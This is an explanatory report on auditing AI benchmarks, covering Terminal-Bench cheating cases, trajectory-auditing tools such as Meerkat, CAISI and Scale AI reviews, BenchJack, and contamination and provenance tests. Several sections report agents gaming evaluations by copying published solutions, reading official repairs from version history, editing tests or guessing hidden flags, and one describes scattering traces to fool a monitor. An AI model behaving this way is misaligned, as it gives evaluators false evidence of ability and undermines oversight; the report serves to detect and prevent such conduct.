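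Jiang ran the simulation with a robot that never moved. An older version of the scoring code still counted teapots as fallen in 87% of trials, and objects in another group of tasks as fallen every time. The current version found no falls in 5,720 checks. The older code had compared each object's position with an incorrect starting position. In one group of tasks, the recorded starting height was about 7 centimetres too high, so an object resting normally on the table seemed to have dropped.

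Jiang scored the same recorded runs of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with the older and newer versions of the code. The older version penalised falls only when the robot completed its task, so a model that succeeded more often looked more dangerous.

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89.4% | 36.0% |
| Average cost, older scoring code | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Average cost, current scoring code | 1.1 | 15.3 |

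Under the older code, π0 incurred about 7.1 penalty points per success and SmolVLA about 10.2. Multiplying by their success rates gives 6.3 and 3.7 points per attempt, and failed attempts account for the small remainder. π0 therefore looked less safe mainly because it completed more tasks. When Jiang removed the penalty for falls, the difference almost disappeared. Under the current code, SmolVLA looks less safe, but Jiang does not consider this code a proven measure of safety either, because nearly all of the new gap comes from failed attempts, in which SmolVLA touched more obstacles.

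The leaderboard did not record which version had scored each entry, so Jiang looked for evidence in the published numbers. In a different group of tasks, another fault in the older code made the cost exactly ten times the success rate, so a model that succeeded 40% of the time would have a cost of 4. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 fit this pattern. That doesn't prove the older code scored all 26, but it makes any comparison between them and newer entries doubtful. The developers had labelled their update a "non-breaking change", and the version that most users would install still contained the fault in November 2026.

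Jiang recommends publishing each result with a card that identifies the exact versions of the scoring code and simulator, the starting conditions and the random seeds. Organisers should also log every run so they can rescore old entries after a correction without repeating the test. The motionless robot would make a good routine check whenever someone changes the scoring code, since it needs no AI model and runs on an ordinary processor.

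## Reading the records of AI agents' runs

The automatic grader of an agent benchmark usually examines only the agent's final output, such as a repaired program or an answer file. The agent's trajectory shows how it produced that output, and can reveal that the entrant supplied answers through the harness or that the agent took a shortcut nobody told it to take, such as looking up a published solution. Both lead to an unearned pass, but supplying answers is a reason to remove the entrant, while an unprompted shortcut is mainly a reason to rescore the run and repair the task.

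### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 cases

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks, such as configuring a web server, that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Entrants run their own agents and upload the results to a public leaderboard. In a notice to users, Terminal-Bench described four incidents involving three entrants.

| Entry | What the organisers found | Entrant's explanation | Outcome |
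|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | Altered time limits, on the earlier Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Did not know that this was cheating | OpenBlock resubmitted soon afterwards |
| OB-1 again | Encrypted solutions inside the agent's program | None reported, but a public apology | Removed |
| Pilot, from QuantFlow | The test files for each task, uploaded while setting up the agent | An accident in adapting code from its own testing system | Removed and invited to resubmit |
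| ForgeCode | Solutions that the agent downloaded and copied into its own instruction file | None reported | Affected runs rescored to zero |

QuantFlow's explanation is plausible, because developers often test an agent with the graders attached and could forget to detach them. OpenBlock's encrypted solutions are much harder to explain as an accident. Like the winner of Kaggle's PetFinder contest, OpenBlock had put answers inside the program and disguised them.

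Terminal-Bench responded with new rules. Entrants must supply a trajectory for every passing trial, and an AI judge reads all of them. The organisers call it reward hacking when an agent passes by exploiting a loophole without showing the intended ability, and they score the trial zero. They use "cheating" only for entrants who alter the benchmark to gain an advantage or give their agent information about particular tasks. They remove such submissions immediately and decide case by case whether the entrant may return.

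Entrants can challenge the judge's findings, and the organisers promised to publish the judge's code so that entrants could check their runs before uploading them. This is fair to honest teams, who may not know that their agent has found a solution online, but publishing the code also lets a dishonest team revise its entry until the judge accepts it.

A bigger weakness is that the entrant still runs the agent and produces the record. A harness that passed a hidden answer to the model could leave that step out of the record. First Proof's organisers avoided this in their later rounds by running every system themselves. Terminal-Bench automatically checks for altered settings, but otherwise relies partly on users to notice cheating after results are published.

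### Searching many trajectories together

Terminal-Bench treated ForgeCode's case as reward hacking by the agent. Stein, Brown and colleagues audited the entry with Meerkat, a program they built to find evidence spread across the records of many runs. Their paper, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, reached the harsher conclusion that the developer's harness had supplied the answers.

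A judge that reads one trajectory at a time can miss evidence that is spread across several. An agent that writes down a correct answer without much work may have been clever or lucky, but that explanation is less likely if it does so in all five attempts at a difficult task and mentions the same instruction file each time. Meerkat uses four steps to look for sets of trajectories that together break a rule.

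1. It converts each trajectory into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar trajectories have similar numbers.
2. It sorts the trajectories into clusters, and groups similar clusters into larger ones.
3. It gives an AI agent the trajectories, the map of clusters and a rule written in ordinary language, such as a ban on passing the tests by a shortcut.
4. The agent searches the clusters, reads suspicious trajectories closely and compares them. It returns an overall verdict, a score for each trajectory and the sets it considers to be evidence.

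The clusters let the agent skip large groups of ordinary runs. Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections whose violations they already knew, scoring from 0 to 1 how well it ranked those violations above everything else. In one test, six requests that looked harmless but added up to a harmful one were mixed with about 600 others. With one of the models they tried, a judge that read each request separately scored 0.012, about the same as random guessing, and Meerkat scored 0.142.

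Meerkat's advantage was smaller for shortcuts on coding tasks, where a single trajectory often contains enough evidence. In sets of 100 trajectories from one benchmark, Meerkat scored 0.89 and the separate judge scored 0.79. On another benchmark, the separate judge scored slightly higher, 0.52 to 0.48. Organisers therefore have most reason to use a method like Meerkat when they suspect a pattern across runs, such as one caused by a harness that contains answers.

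### The audit of ForgeCode

On 30 March 2026, ForgeCode's entry led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with 81.8%, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat on its 364 passing trajectories and on 900 from six other harnesses. They confirmed that ForgeCode's agent had been given the answer in nine trajectories, on two tasks. In the trajectories from the other six harnesses, they found one attempted shortcut, which failed.

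One of the two tasks was to find which model had led a public ranking in August 2025. In all four passing runs, the agent did some real research but found no support for the answer it gave. It then copied the expected answer from an instruction file and "verified" it against the same file. The other task was to work out from 10,000 rows of data which variables influenced one another. In all five passing runs, the agent skipped the analysis and wrote the correct diagram, which it said came from its guidelines.

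The instruction file for the ranking task also mentioned an earlier run that had scored zero, and gave the wrong answer submitted in that run. This doesn't fit well with Terminal-Bench's account of an agent that downloads a solution as it starts work, unless somebody had put notes on the earlier run online. It fits better with a harness that carried information over from one graded attempt to the next. But the instruction files are unpublished, and Stein and colleagues saw only the parts that the agent had displayed in its trajectories. There is strong evidence that the agent received answers, but weaker evidence that anyone at ForgeCode intended it to. Terminal-Bench's new rules require trajectories only for passing trials, so an auditor might not get the record of a failed run like the one mentioned in the file.

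How much the answers helped ForgeCode depends on which runs are counted. The entry attempted each of 89 tasks five times and passed 364 of the 445 trials. Without the nine confirmed cases, it would have had 355 passes, or 79.8%, still just ahead of the two best-scoring rivals in the audit, which had 79% each.

Stein and colleagues also made a broader estimate. In 110 of the passing trajectories, the agent mentioned the instruction file or "project guidelines". They replaced the results of runs that referred to the file with those of the next-best entry using the same model. This lowered ForgeCode's score to 71.7% and moved it from 1st place to 14th.

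The broader estimate removes about 45 passes, of which only nine are confirmed cases. It is correct only if ForgeCode's advantage in all the other affected runs was also illegitimate. Many of the files seem to have contained ordinary advice, such as how to install a program, and giving an agent good general advice is a large part of a harness's purpose. In Stein and colleagues' examples, the comparison entry also made only one attempt at each task, so some of its failures may have been bad luck. However, ForgeCode's agent passed several of these tasks five times out of five, so it is hard to believe that the nine confirmed cases were the only ones. The fair score is probably between 71.7% and 79.8%.

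Meerkat's results depended heavily on the model used for the search. With Claude Opus 4.6 it found both tasks and raised one false alarm. With GPT-5.4 it found one task and raised three false alarms, and with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini it found neither and raised four. On one difficult test case, using 13 times as much reasoning also raised the chance of success from 10% to 50%. An audit that uses a weaker model or little computation and finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

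An entrant who knows how the clusters are made can also interfere with them. Stein and colleagues added text to related trajectories to scatter them across unrelated clusters, and Meerkat's score on a hard set of cases fell from 0.10 to 0.01. An organiser that accepts records from entrants should therefore keep at least part of its method private.

### How the US centre reviews its own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models in its own harness and is concerned with agents that find shortcuts on their own. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This definition suits measurement, because a copied answer is equally weak evidence of ability if the model copied it innocently, but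 it would be a poor standard for punishing an entrant.

In late 2025 CAISI searched its old logs with an AI review tool and sorted what it found into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it would not have in the real situation. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

Successful cases were rare. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that involve finding a secret string, CAISI found that GPT-5 used a published solution in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a later version of the code in two cases, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the fault. On CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a specified weakness, several models produced the required effect in some other way. These models are now more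 than a year old, so the counts are more useful as examples than as current rates.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string of at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restored the original tests before scoring. An organiser that reads only passing trajectories will miss these attempts, which don't affect the score but show which weaknesses agents are already trying to exploit.

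CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI developed the review tool. CAISI began with deliberately overzealous AI reviewers, which flagged such things as every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the official one. People then checked the flagged cases and used them to improve the reviewers' instructions. CAISI preferred to start with too many false alarms because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case the reviewer failed to flag.

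Several models reviewed each trajectory independently. When their verdicts differed, the instructions were often unclear, so CAISI rewrote them. It also gave the models the intended solution and told them whether each attempt had passed, which they had trouble working out. The models cited message numbers so that a person could find the relevant passage quickly, and CAISI kept the human verdicts to test later versions of the tool. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, though it accepts that the tool may have missed others.

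Reviews of agents' runs are more reliable when a benchmark's publisher provides a machine-readable file of the intended solutions. But agents may find the file during a test, or developers may train on it, so CAISI suggests sharing such files only on request.

The review also exposed faults in CAISI's own rules. CAISI had not told models that looking up Cybench solutions was forbidden. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up anything more about the weakness, even though it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. The new rule allows agents to inspect that code but not to search for analyses of the weakness or ready-made attacks. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms because they gave reviewers a definite standard to apply. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline, while agents on hacking tests may install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

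Published records of agents' runs can help even when nobody has cheated. CAISI read records published by other evaluators and discovered that those evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it. Scores from the two settings are not strictly comparable, and the benchmark's documentation did not specify which setting was correct.

### Scale AI's four-stage review

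In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which also produces benchmarks, published a more formal method. Their paper, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), defines the "integrity gap" as the share of passes that are unearned.

They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the record of the run contains evidence of a specific way of bypassing the test, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. For example, one agent put its tests in a new file although the task's marking scheme required an existing one, and the grader passed it anyway. That pass was unearned but wasn't a violation, because the fault lay with the grader. Another agent committed a violation by fetching the published version of the exact file it was supposed to write and reproducing its contents.

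Every passing trajectory goes through the same stages.

1. An automatic scan looks for warning signs, such as use of a project's version history, contact with outside websites or changes to files that affect the grade. The results guide the judges, but a trajectory with no warning signs still goes to them.
2. A language model acts as first judge. It reads the trajectory, the scan, the grader's output and the submission, and labels the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. It must treat a pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise.
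3. A second judge argues the opposite case. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second tries to establish a violation, without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge rejected the pass, the second reads its reasons and tests whether the evidence supports them.
4. If the two judges disagree, a different model arbitrates. This changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

Adding an opposing judge is sensible because a single model can easily accept the first plausible account of a long trajectory. But the judges' verdicts are still not independent, because language models are trained on much the same text and may miss the same things. Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two human experts with different backgrounds.

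### Violations on SWE-Bench Pro

Luo and colleagues applied the method to 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. Violation rates were highest on SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair or extend real software. The table gives results for tasks on which the compared models had passing trajectories, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| Model | Tasks passed | Violations | All unearned passes |
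|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 49 | 24% (15–38%) | 24% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 73% (60–84%) | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 36 | 11% (4–25%) | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex (OpenAI) | 104 | 2% (1–7%) | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 68% (59–76%) | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96 | 0% (0–4%) | 4% |

In most of the violations, the agents found the official repair in the project's version history, which had been left in the test environment. Violations were much rarer on most of the other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, the rate ranged from 0% to 13%.

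Excluding passes with violations reverses the ranking of the two models. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its sample and Fable 5.1 passed 36, so a leaderboard would rank the older model well ahead. But Fable 5 had violations on 39 of the tasks it passed, which leaves 13 passes, or 19% of the sample. Fable 5.1 had violations on four, which leaves 32, or 46%. The 19% may underestimate Fable 5's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found the answers.

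The fall in violations partly reflects how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. A model that stops copying an answer may fail the task, and the task then drops out of the comparison. But this explains only a small part of the difference between the two Fable models. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 (67%) and Fable 5.1 on four.

A more serious difficulty is that the test conditions differed. The researchers used existing runs, in which access to the internet and to version histories varied. If the official repairs were harder to reach when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tested, the rates would have fallen even if the models had been just as willing to copy. Luo and colleagues accept that a change in conditions might have contributed, and do not attribute the fall to better behavior by the models. Running the old and new models again in the same environment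 would show whether the models themselves had changed.

Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task while Fable 5 had one, and the researchers counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt contained one. The extra attempts gave Opus 4.7 more chances to have a violation counted, so they cannot explain why Fable 5's rate was so much higher. The two companies' models also ran in different harnesses. Both GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 of their tasks, which suggests that somebody chose those tasks because the models could pass them. The table therefore doesn't reliably show which company's models cheat more, but it is good evidence that agents copied many answers on this benchmark.

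### How reliable the judges' labels are

To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trajectories. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 cases, or 87%. But their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.25. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two figures here imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, because both people gave most of the trajectories the same label, so the observed 87% is only slightly better than chance. Kappa can seem too low when one label is so common, and it rose to 0.54 when the researchers also separated violations from other unearned passes. Even so, 39 cases with so little variety are a weak basis for judging thousands.

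The same person was stricter in every disagreement, so the two seem to have understood the cases similarly but applied different thresholds. A consistent difference like this is easier to fix than random error, for example by writing down more examples of borderline cases.

The AI judges matched the two people on all 31 cases where the people agreed on all three labels. With so few cases, the true error rate on such cases could still be as high as about 10%. The comparison also leaves out the eight cases that the people found hard to agree on, where the AI judges would be most likely to go wrong. A larger sample labelled by people outside the company would be much more convincing.

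### Closing one route to an answer

Once a review has found a shortcut, the organiser can repair the task. Luo and colleagues found that repeating the recorded shortcut is not enough to test the repair, because an agent may reach the same answer by another route.

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an early repair removed the protected material from the version history, so the recorded shortcut no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and agents found it in one of seven new attempts at the repaired task. The researchers deleted the copy and ran the task again with two models. No attempt reached the hidden test, and one passed legitimately.

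A handful of fresh attempts can easily miss a leak like this. If an agent finds it in one attempt out of seven, the chance that eight attempts all miss it is about 29%, since (6/7)^8 is about 0.29. An organiser would need about 20 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A more capable model released a year later might also find a route that no earlier model tried.

In another task, agents had to reconstruct a robot's geometry from the files provided. Three models instead found the robot's published description, each in a different place online. Blocking those addresses one by one would not have worked, so the researchers cut off outside network access. Each model then had three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, and no other model passed. That pass showed that the fix had not made the task impossible to pass honestly, which would have made it useless as a test.

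The organiser also has to make the change where it will take effect. One task had a setting that revealed which entry in the version history contained the official repair, but the program that ran the task never read it, so deleting the setting would have looked like a fix and changed nothing. Luo and colleagues followed only three tasks through the full process, so they have shown that these problems occur but not how often.

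### Checking the benchmark before anyone uses it

An organiser can also look for weaknesses before any agent has run. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark gives out and grades tasks, searches for known kinds of flaw, and then tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything.

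BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them. The flaws fell into eight classes, including answers stored where the agent can read them, graders that share an environment with the agent, and graders that accept results the agent could have altered. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Those that affect every task are much more urgent, since an agent that finds one can use it throughout the benchmark.

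Wang and colleagues argue that reading trajectories is a poor substitute for checking a benchmark early, because a review can find a weakness only after an agent has exploited it, the organiser has to pay to review every run, and AI judges are unreliable. These are good reasons for an early check, but it can't show whether any published score is wrong. BenchJack could exploit almost every task on SWE-Bench Pro, yet Luo and colleagues found that the share of passed tasks with violations ranged from 0% to 73%, depending on the model. An organiser needs the trajectories to decide which scores to correct.

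An early check also does not detect an entrant who hides answers in the harness. BenchJack does not test for this, because its attacks may use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run. It could not have found OB-1's encrypted solutions, which were in the entry, not the benchmark.

BenchJack's results with repairs were similar to Scale AI's. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original attacks worked. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. Some of the others ran the agent and the grader with so little separation that they needed a redesign. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

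Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool presented in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), looks for faulty tasks, including ones that unfairly fail an honest agent because the instructions are ambiguous or the tests too narrow. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran it on eight benchmarks, once with only the task files and once with recorded trajectories as well. With the trajectories, it reported major faults in a further 8.5% of tasks on average. The files-only audit caught only about half of the major faults that the fuller audit found, but it also flagged some problems that the fuller audit did not.

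Most of the extra findings were problems that appear when a task runs, such as a missing program or a setting that has changed since somebody wrote the task. Unclear descriptions are easier to find in the files. An organiser with a limited budget could reasonably audit the files before launch, when problems are easy to fix, and then use trajectories from the first few entries to find what the audit missed.

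### Reviewing every trial in OWE-Bench

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which the company Mercor published in November 2026, combined a well-protected benchmark with a review of every run. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster. Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times, for 2,912 trials.

Before the launch, the developers looked for weaknesses in each task by telling agents to get high scores without doing the work and giving them the grader's source code. The final grader runs offline and separately from the agent, uses its own clean copies of the checking code, and scores the work on cases the agent has never seen. Agents can search only a copy of the web from 1 October 2026, before the tasks were public, so they can't find published solutions.

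AI reviewers then read the records of all 2,912 trials, including those that scored nothing, and people checked every case that counted towards the results. They found attempts to exploit the test in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score, and attempts to recover hidden answers failed. In eight trials, the agent had earned some credit after breaking the rules, mostly by returning stored copies of example designs, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no ranking changed.

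This rate can't be compared directly with Scale AI's, which counted violations only among passed tasks. Few exploits succeeded, probably in large part because of the separate grader and restricted web access. Google's Gemini 4 Argon attempted exploits most often, in 11 of its 208 trials, but seven of those were on a single task, so the figure may reflect an opportunity in that task as much as a general tendency.

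Cole and colleagues counted an attempt only if the agent's commands showed its purpose, but did not require the agent to state an intention. A record may not show all of a model's reasoning, so a standard based on actions treats models more equally than one based on their stated motives. The reviewers left 11 borderline cases out of the count, but the developers published them alongside the counted ones, with the step numbers where the relevant actions occurred. Readers who would apply a different standard can recalculate the totals.

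## Checking what a model was trained on

A trajectory begins when the test begins, so it can't show help that a model received earlier. A model that learned a benchmark's answers in training can write a sensible solution without opening a forbidden file or website, so a reviewer would see nothing wrong. An organiser may need to ask whether the model saw the test in training, whether its developer built it from somebody else's model, and whether the developer trained it as described. These questions need different evidence, because a model can be entirely its developer's own work and still have memorised the test.

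### Keeping the test out of the training data

The simplest protection is to use problems that no model could have seen, such as First Proof's unpublished research problems or a private test set. A test is hard to keep secret once it has been used. IOAI barred the organisations in its 2026 AI track from publishing or sharing the tasks before IOAI published them. The rule limits leaks to others, but each organisation still had a copy, which could end up in the training data for its next model.

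An organiser can also restrict which models may enter. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which runs contests for open models on olympiad-style problems, has required models to be released before a set date. A model can't have trained on problems written after its weights were made public. This only holds for weights that people can download and keep, because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. The date limit doesn't cover further training by entrants, so the problems still have to stay secret until the contest ends. The limit also excludes the newest models, which may be the ones people most want tested.

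In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with a stricter condition. Entrants may build only on OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, three families of fully open models, whose developers release the training data as well as the weights. Anyone who suspects that a problem resembles an old one can search that data instead of guessing from the model's behaviour. The disadvantage is that the condition excludes most of the strongest open-weight models, because their developers keep the training data private.

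### The ordering test

If the training data is secret, an outsider has to look for traces of the test in the model itself. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the clearest methods. The order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a model should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one unless it was trained on the file and learned the order.

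A language model gives a probability to each word or part of a word, based on the text before it. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the likelihood of the whole text, which is higher when the model predicts the text better.

1. The tester joins the questions in their published order and calculates the model's likelihood for the result.
2. The tester shuffles the questions m times and calculates the likelihood of each shuffled version.
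3. The tester counts the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the published order. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, p = 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. For a model that had never seen the file, the published order would score highest only about once in 100 such tests. The chance that the model is contaminated also depends on how likely contamination was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that chance is 99%.

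With m shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (m + 1), so very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid this by dividing the benchmark into blocks, typically 50. They shuffle the questions within each block and calculate how much more likely the published order is than the average shuffle. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the average difference across the blocks is greater than zero. A small difference in favor of the published order can be strong evidence if it appears in nearly every block.

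To see how sensitive the test was, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten added benchmarks. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared only once. In further trials, it detected some benchmarks that appeared twice, and the detection threshold was around four copies. At ten copies the evidence was very strong, with a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion for one benchmark.

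Oren and colleagues then tested five existing models on seven benchmarks. Only one of the 35 results stood out, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They treat this result as borderline. Even if none of the models had seen any of the benchmarks, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one p-value that small (1 − 0.999^35 ≈ 0.03).

### What the ordering test misses

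The test assumes that every order of the questions is equally natural. If a benchmark numbers its questions or sorts them by topic, the published order may be more predictable to any model, even one that wasn't trained on the benchmark. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark. They also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature, because a positive result there would be a false alarm. The best solution is for benchmark developers to shuffle the questions before publishing them and say that they did.

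The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The test works only if the model saw the questions word for word in the published order. Fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples, usually presents each question separately and in random order, so a developer could fine-tune a model on an entire benchmark without creating a preference for the published order. The test can also miss training on paraphrased questions, because the model may learn the answers without memorising the published wording.

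A low p-value from a properly shuffled benchmark is good evidence of contamination, but a high one is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark. The test is much better at detecting accidental contamination, such as a benchmark file copied along with the rest of a website, than deliberate cheating.

### How often newer tests are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three newer methods on 25 models, using data whose role in training was known.

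- Dataset inference measures how familiar a model seems with the suspect questions and with similar questions that it cannot have seen. If the suspect questions are clearly more familiar, the method reports contamination.
- Post-hoc dataset inference does much the same, but a second model writes the comparison text.
- CoDeC shows the model another item from the same benchmark before each question. Such examples usually help with unfamiliar material, so CoDeC reports contamination if they lower the model's confidence on more than 80% of questions.

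The methods gave the correct answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Zarzecki and colleagues counted inconclusive results as failures, so the methods gave a wrong answer in fewer than 40% of cases. The average combines very different conditions. On samples from a large, well-documented collection of training text, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases because suitable unseen text was available for comparison. CoDeC was right in 16 of 32, only because it reported contamination every time and half the samples had been in the training data.

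Results were worse in a more realistic trial with OLMo 2. Its developers had trained it on the practice questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not on GSM8K's test questions or on two other benchmarks. Dataset inference was right in 12 of 18 cases. An auditor who answered "not contaminated" every time would have been right in 15. All six errors were false alarms about practice questions that the model had not been trained on. The method compared these with the same benchmark's test questions, so a difference in style or difficulty between the two sets may have caused the false alarms.

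On medical models, the same method made the opposite mistake. It missed the practice questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven models trained on them. The researchers had concluded that Google probably didn't train its Gemma 3 models on GSM8K's practice questions, because dataset inference reported contamination in models from Alibaba and Meta but not in Google's. The MedQA results make that conclusion look too confident, because they show that the method can
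miss contamination.

Models trained for extended reasoning are even harder to check. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most detectors lost much of their signal on such models or did little better than chance. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that even a reliable detector can only find past contamination, so a clean result may not hold for the developer's next version.

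With error rates like these, an organiser shouldn't disqualify an entry on a contamination test alone. A positive result is a good reason to ask for the training data or to test the model again on new questions. Zarzecki and colleagues also conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace records of where the training data came from.

### Whether one model comes from another

Some contests require entrants to train their own model, so the organiser needs to know whether an entry began as a copy of someone else's model. Checking this is similar to comparing code in computer chess, except that the organiser compares billions of numbers produced by training rather than written by a person.

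If the weights are available, a tester can use much the same logic as the ordering test. The units inside a neural network have no natural order, and renumbering them consistently doesn't change the network's behaviour. Two independently trained models should therefore be no more alike in their original numbering than after one is renumbered at random. A copy usually keeps the original model's numbering, even after further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this to calculate p-values for the hypothesis that two models were trained independently. It confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

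*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares structures in the weights after removing a pattern that training tends to produce in all models of this type. On small networks and GPT-2 models, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and merged descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly classified three related and seven unrelated public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) in the Llama 2 family. Distilled models, which are trained only on another model's outputs, counted as unrelated. That is correct for a rule against copying weights, but a contest that also forbids distillation would need another check.

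A company that runs its model on its own servers may not share the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses the model's outputs instead. The tester gives the same varied prompts to the suspect model and the model it may have been derived from, and counts how often their answers match. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures that rate with a set of control models and checks whether the two models match clearly more often.

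*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model was derived from a parent model, based on the order of the parent's training data. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. A copy inherits this pattern, while an independently trained model should not show it. But the parent's developer must provide the order of at least some of the data, and the tester must either collect a lot of text generated by the suspect model or train several additional models.

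### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

Controls were crucial in a South Korean dispute in January 2026. The government was running a contest for national AI models trained from scratch, with five consortiums in the first round. On 1 January, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

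Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same direction. But LayerNorm weights normally start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so even unrelated lists point in roughly the same direction. Take two short lists:

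A = 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2

B = 0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2

Their cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.16, or about 0.96. Yet knowing whether a number in A is high or low doesn't help you predict the number in the same place in B. The Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each list's average, is exactly 0.

Upstage replied the next day. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online. Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion that also appears between independent models. He said that only 41% of the word fragments in Solar's vocabulary were also in GLM's, whereas models of the same family usually share more than 70%. He also argued, less convincingly, that because LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% must be completely different.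 Ko had not compared the rest, so his analysis couldn't show that it was different.

Sionic AI then reworked its analysis with a known descendant and an unrelated model for comparison and reported the results in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*.

| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
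| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Microsoft's Phi model was more similar to GLM than Solar was on the measure that had started the dispute. Sionic AI withdrew its technical conclusion, but rightly added that LayerNorm weights alone can neither prove nor disprove the accusation. Comparing GLM with one unrelated model before making the accusation would have exposed the problem.

Another entrant in the same contest, Naver Cloud, had reused weights. Lee (2026) reported that an outside analysis found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the image-processing components of Naver Cloud's model and Alibaba's Qwen, and that Naver admitted using Qwen's component. The figure is almost the same as Ko's, but it is much stronger evidence of reuse, because most weights in a network are scattered around zero and unrelated sets of them have a cosine similarity close to 0.

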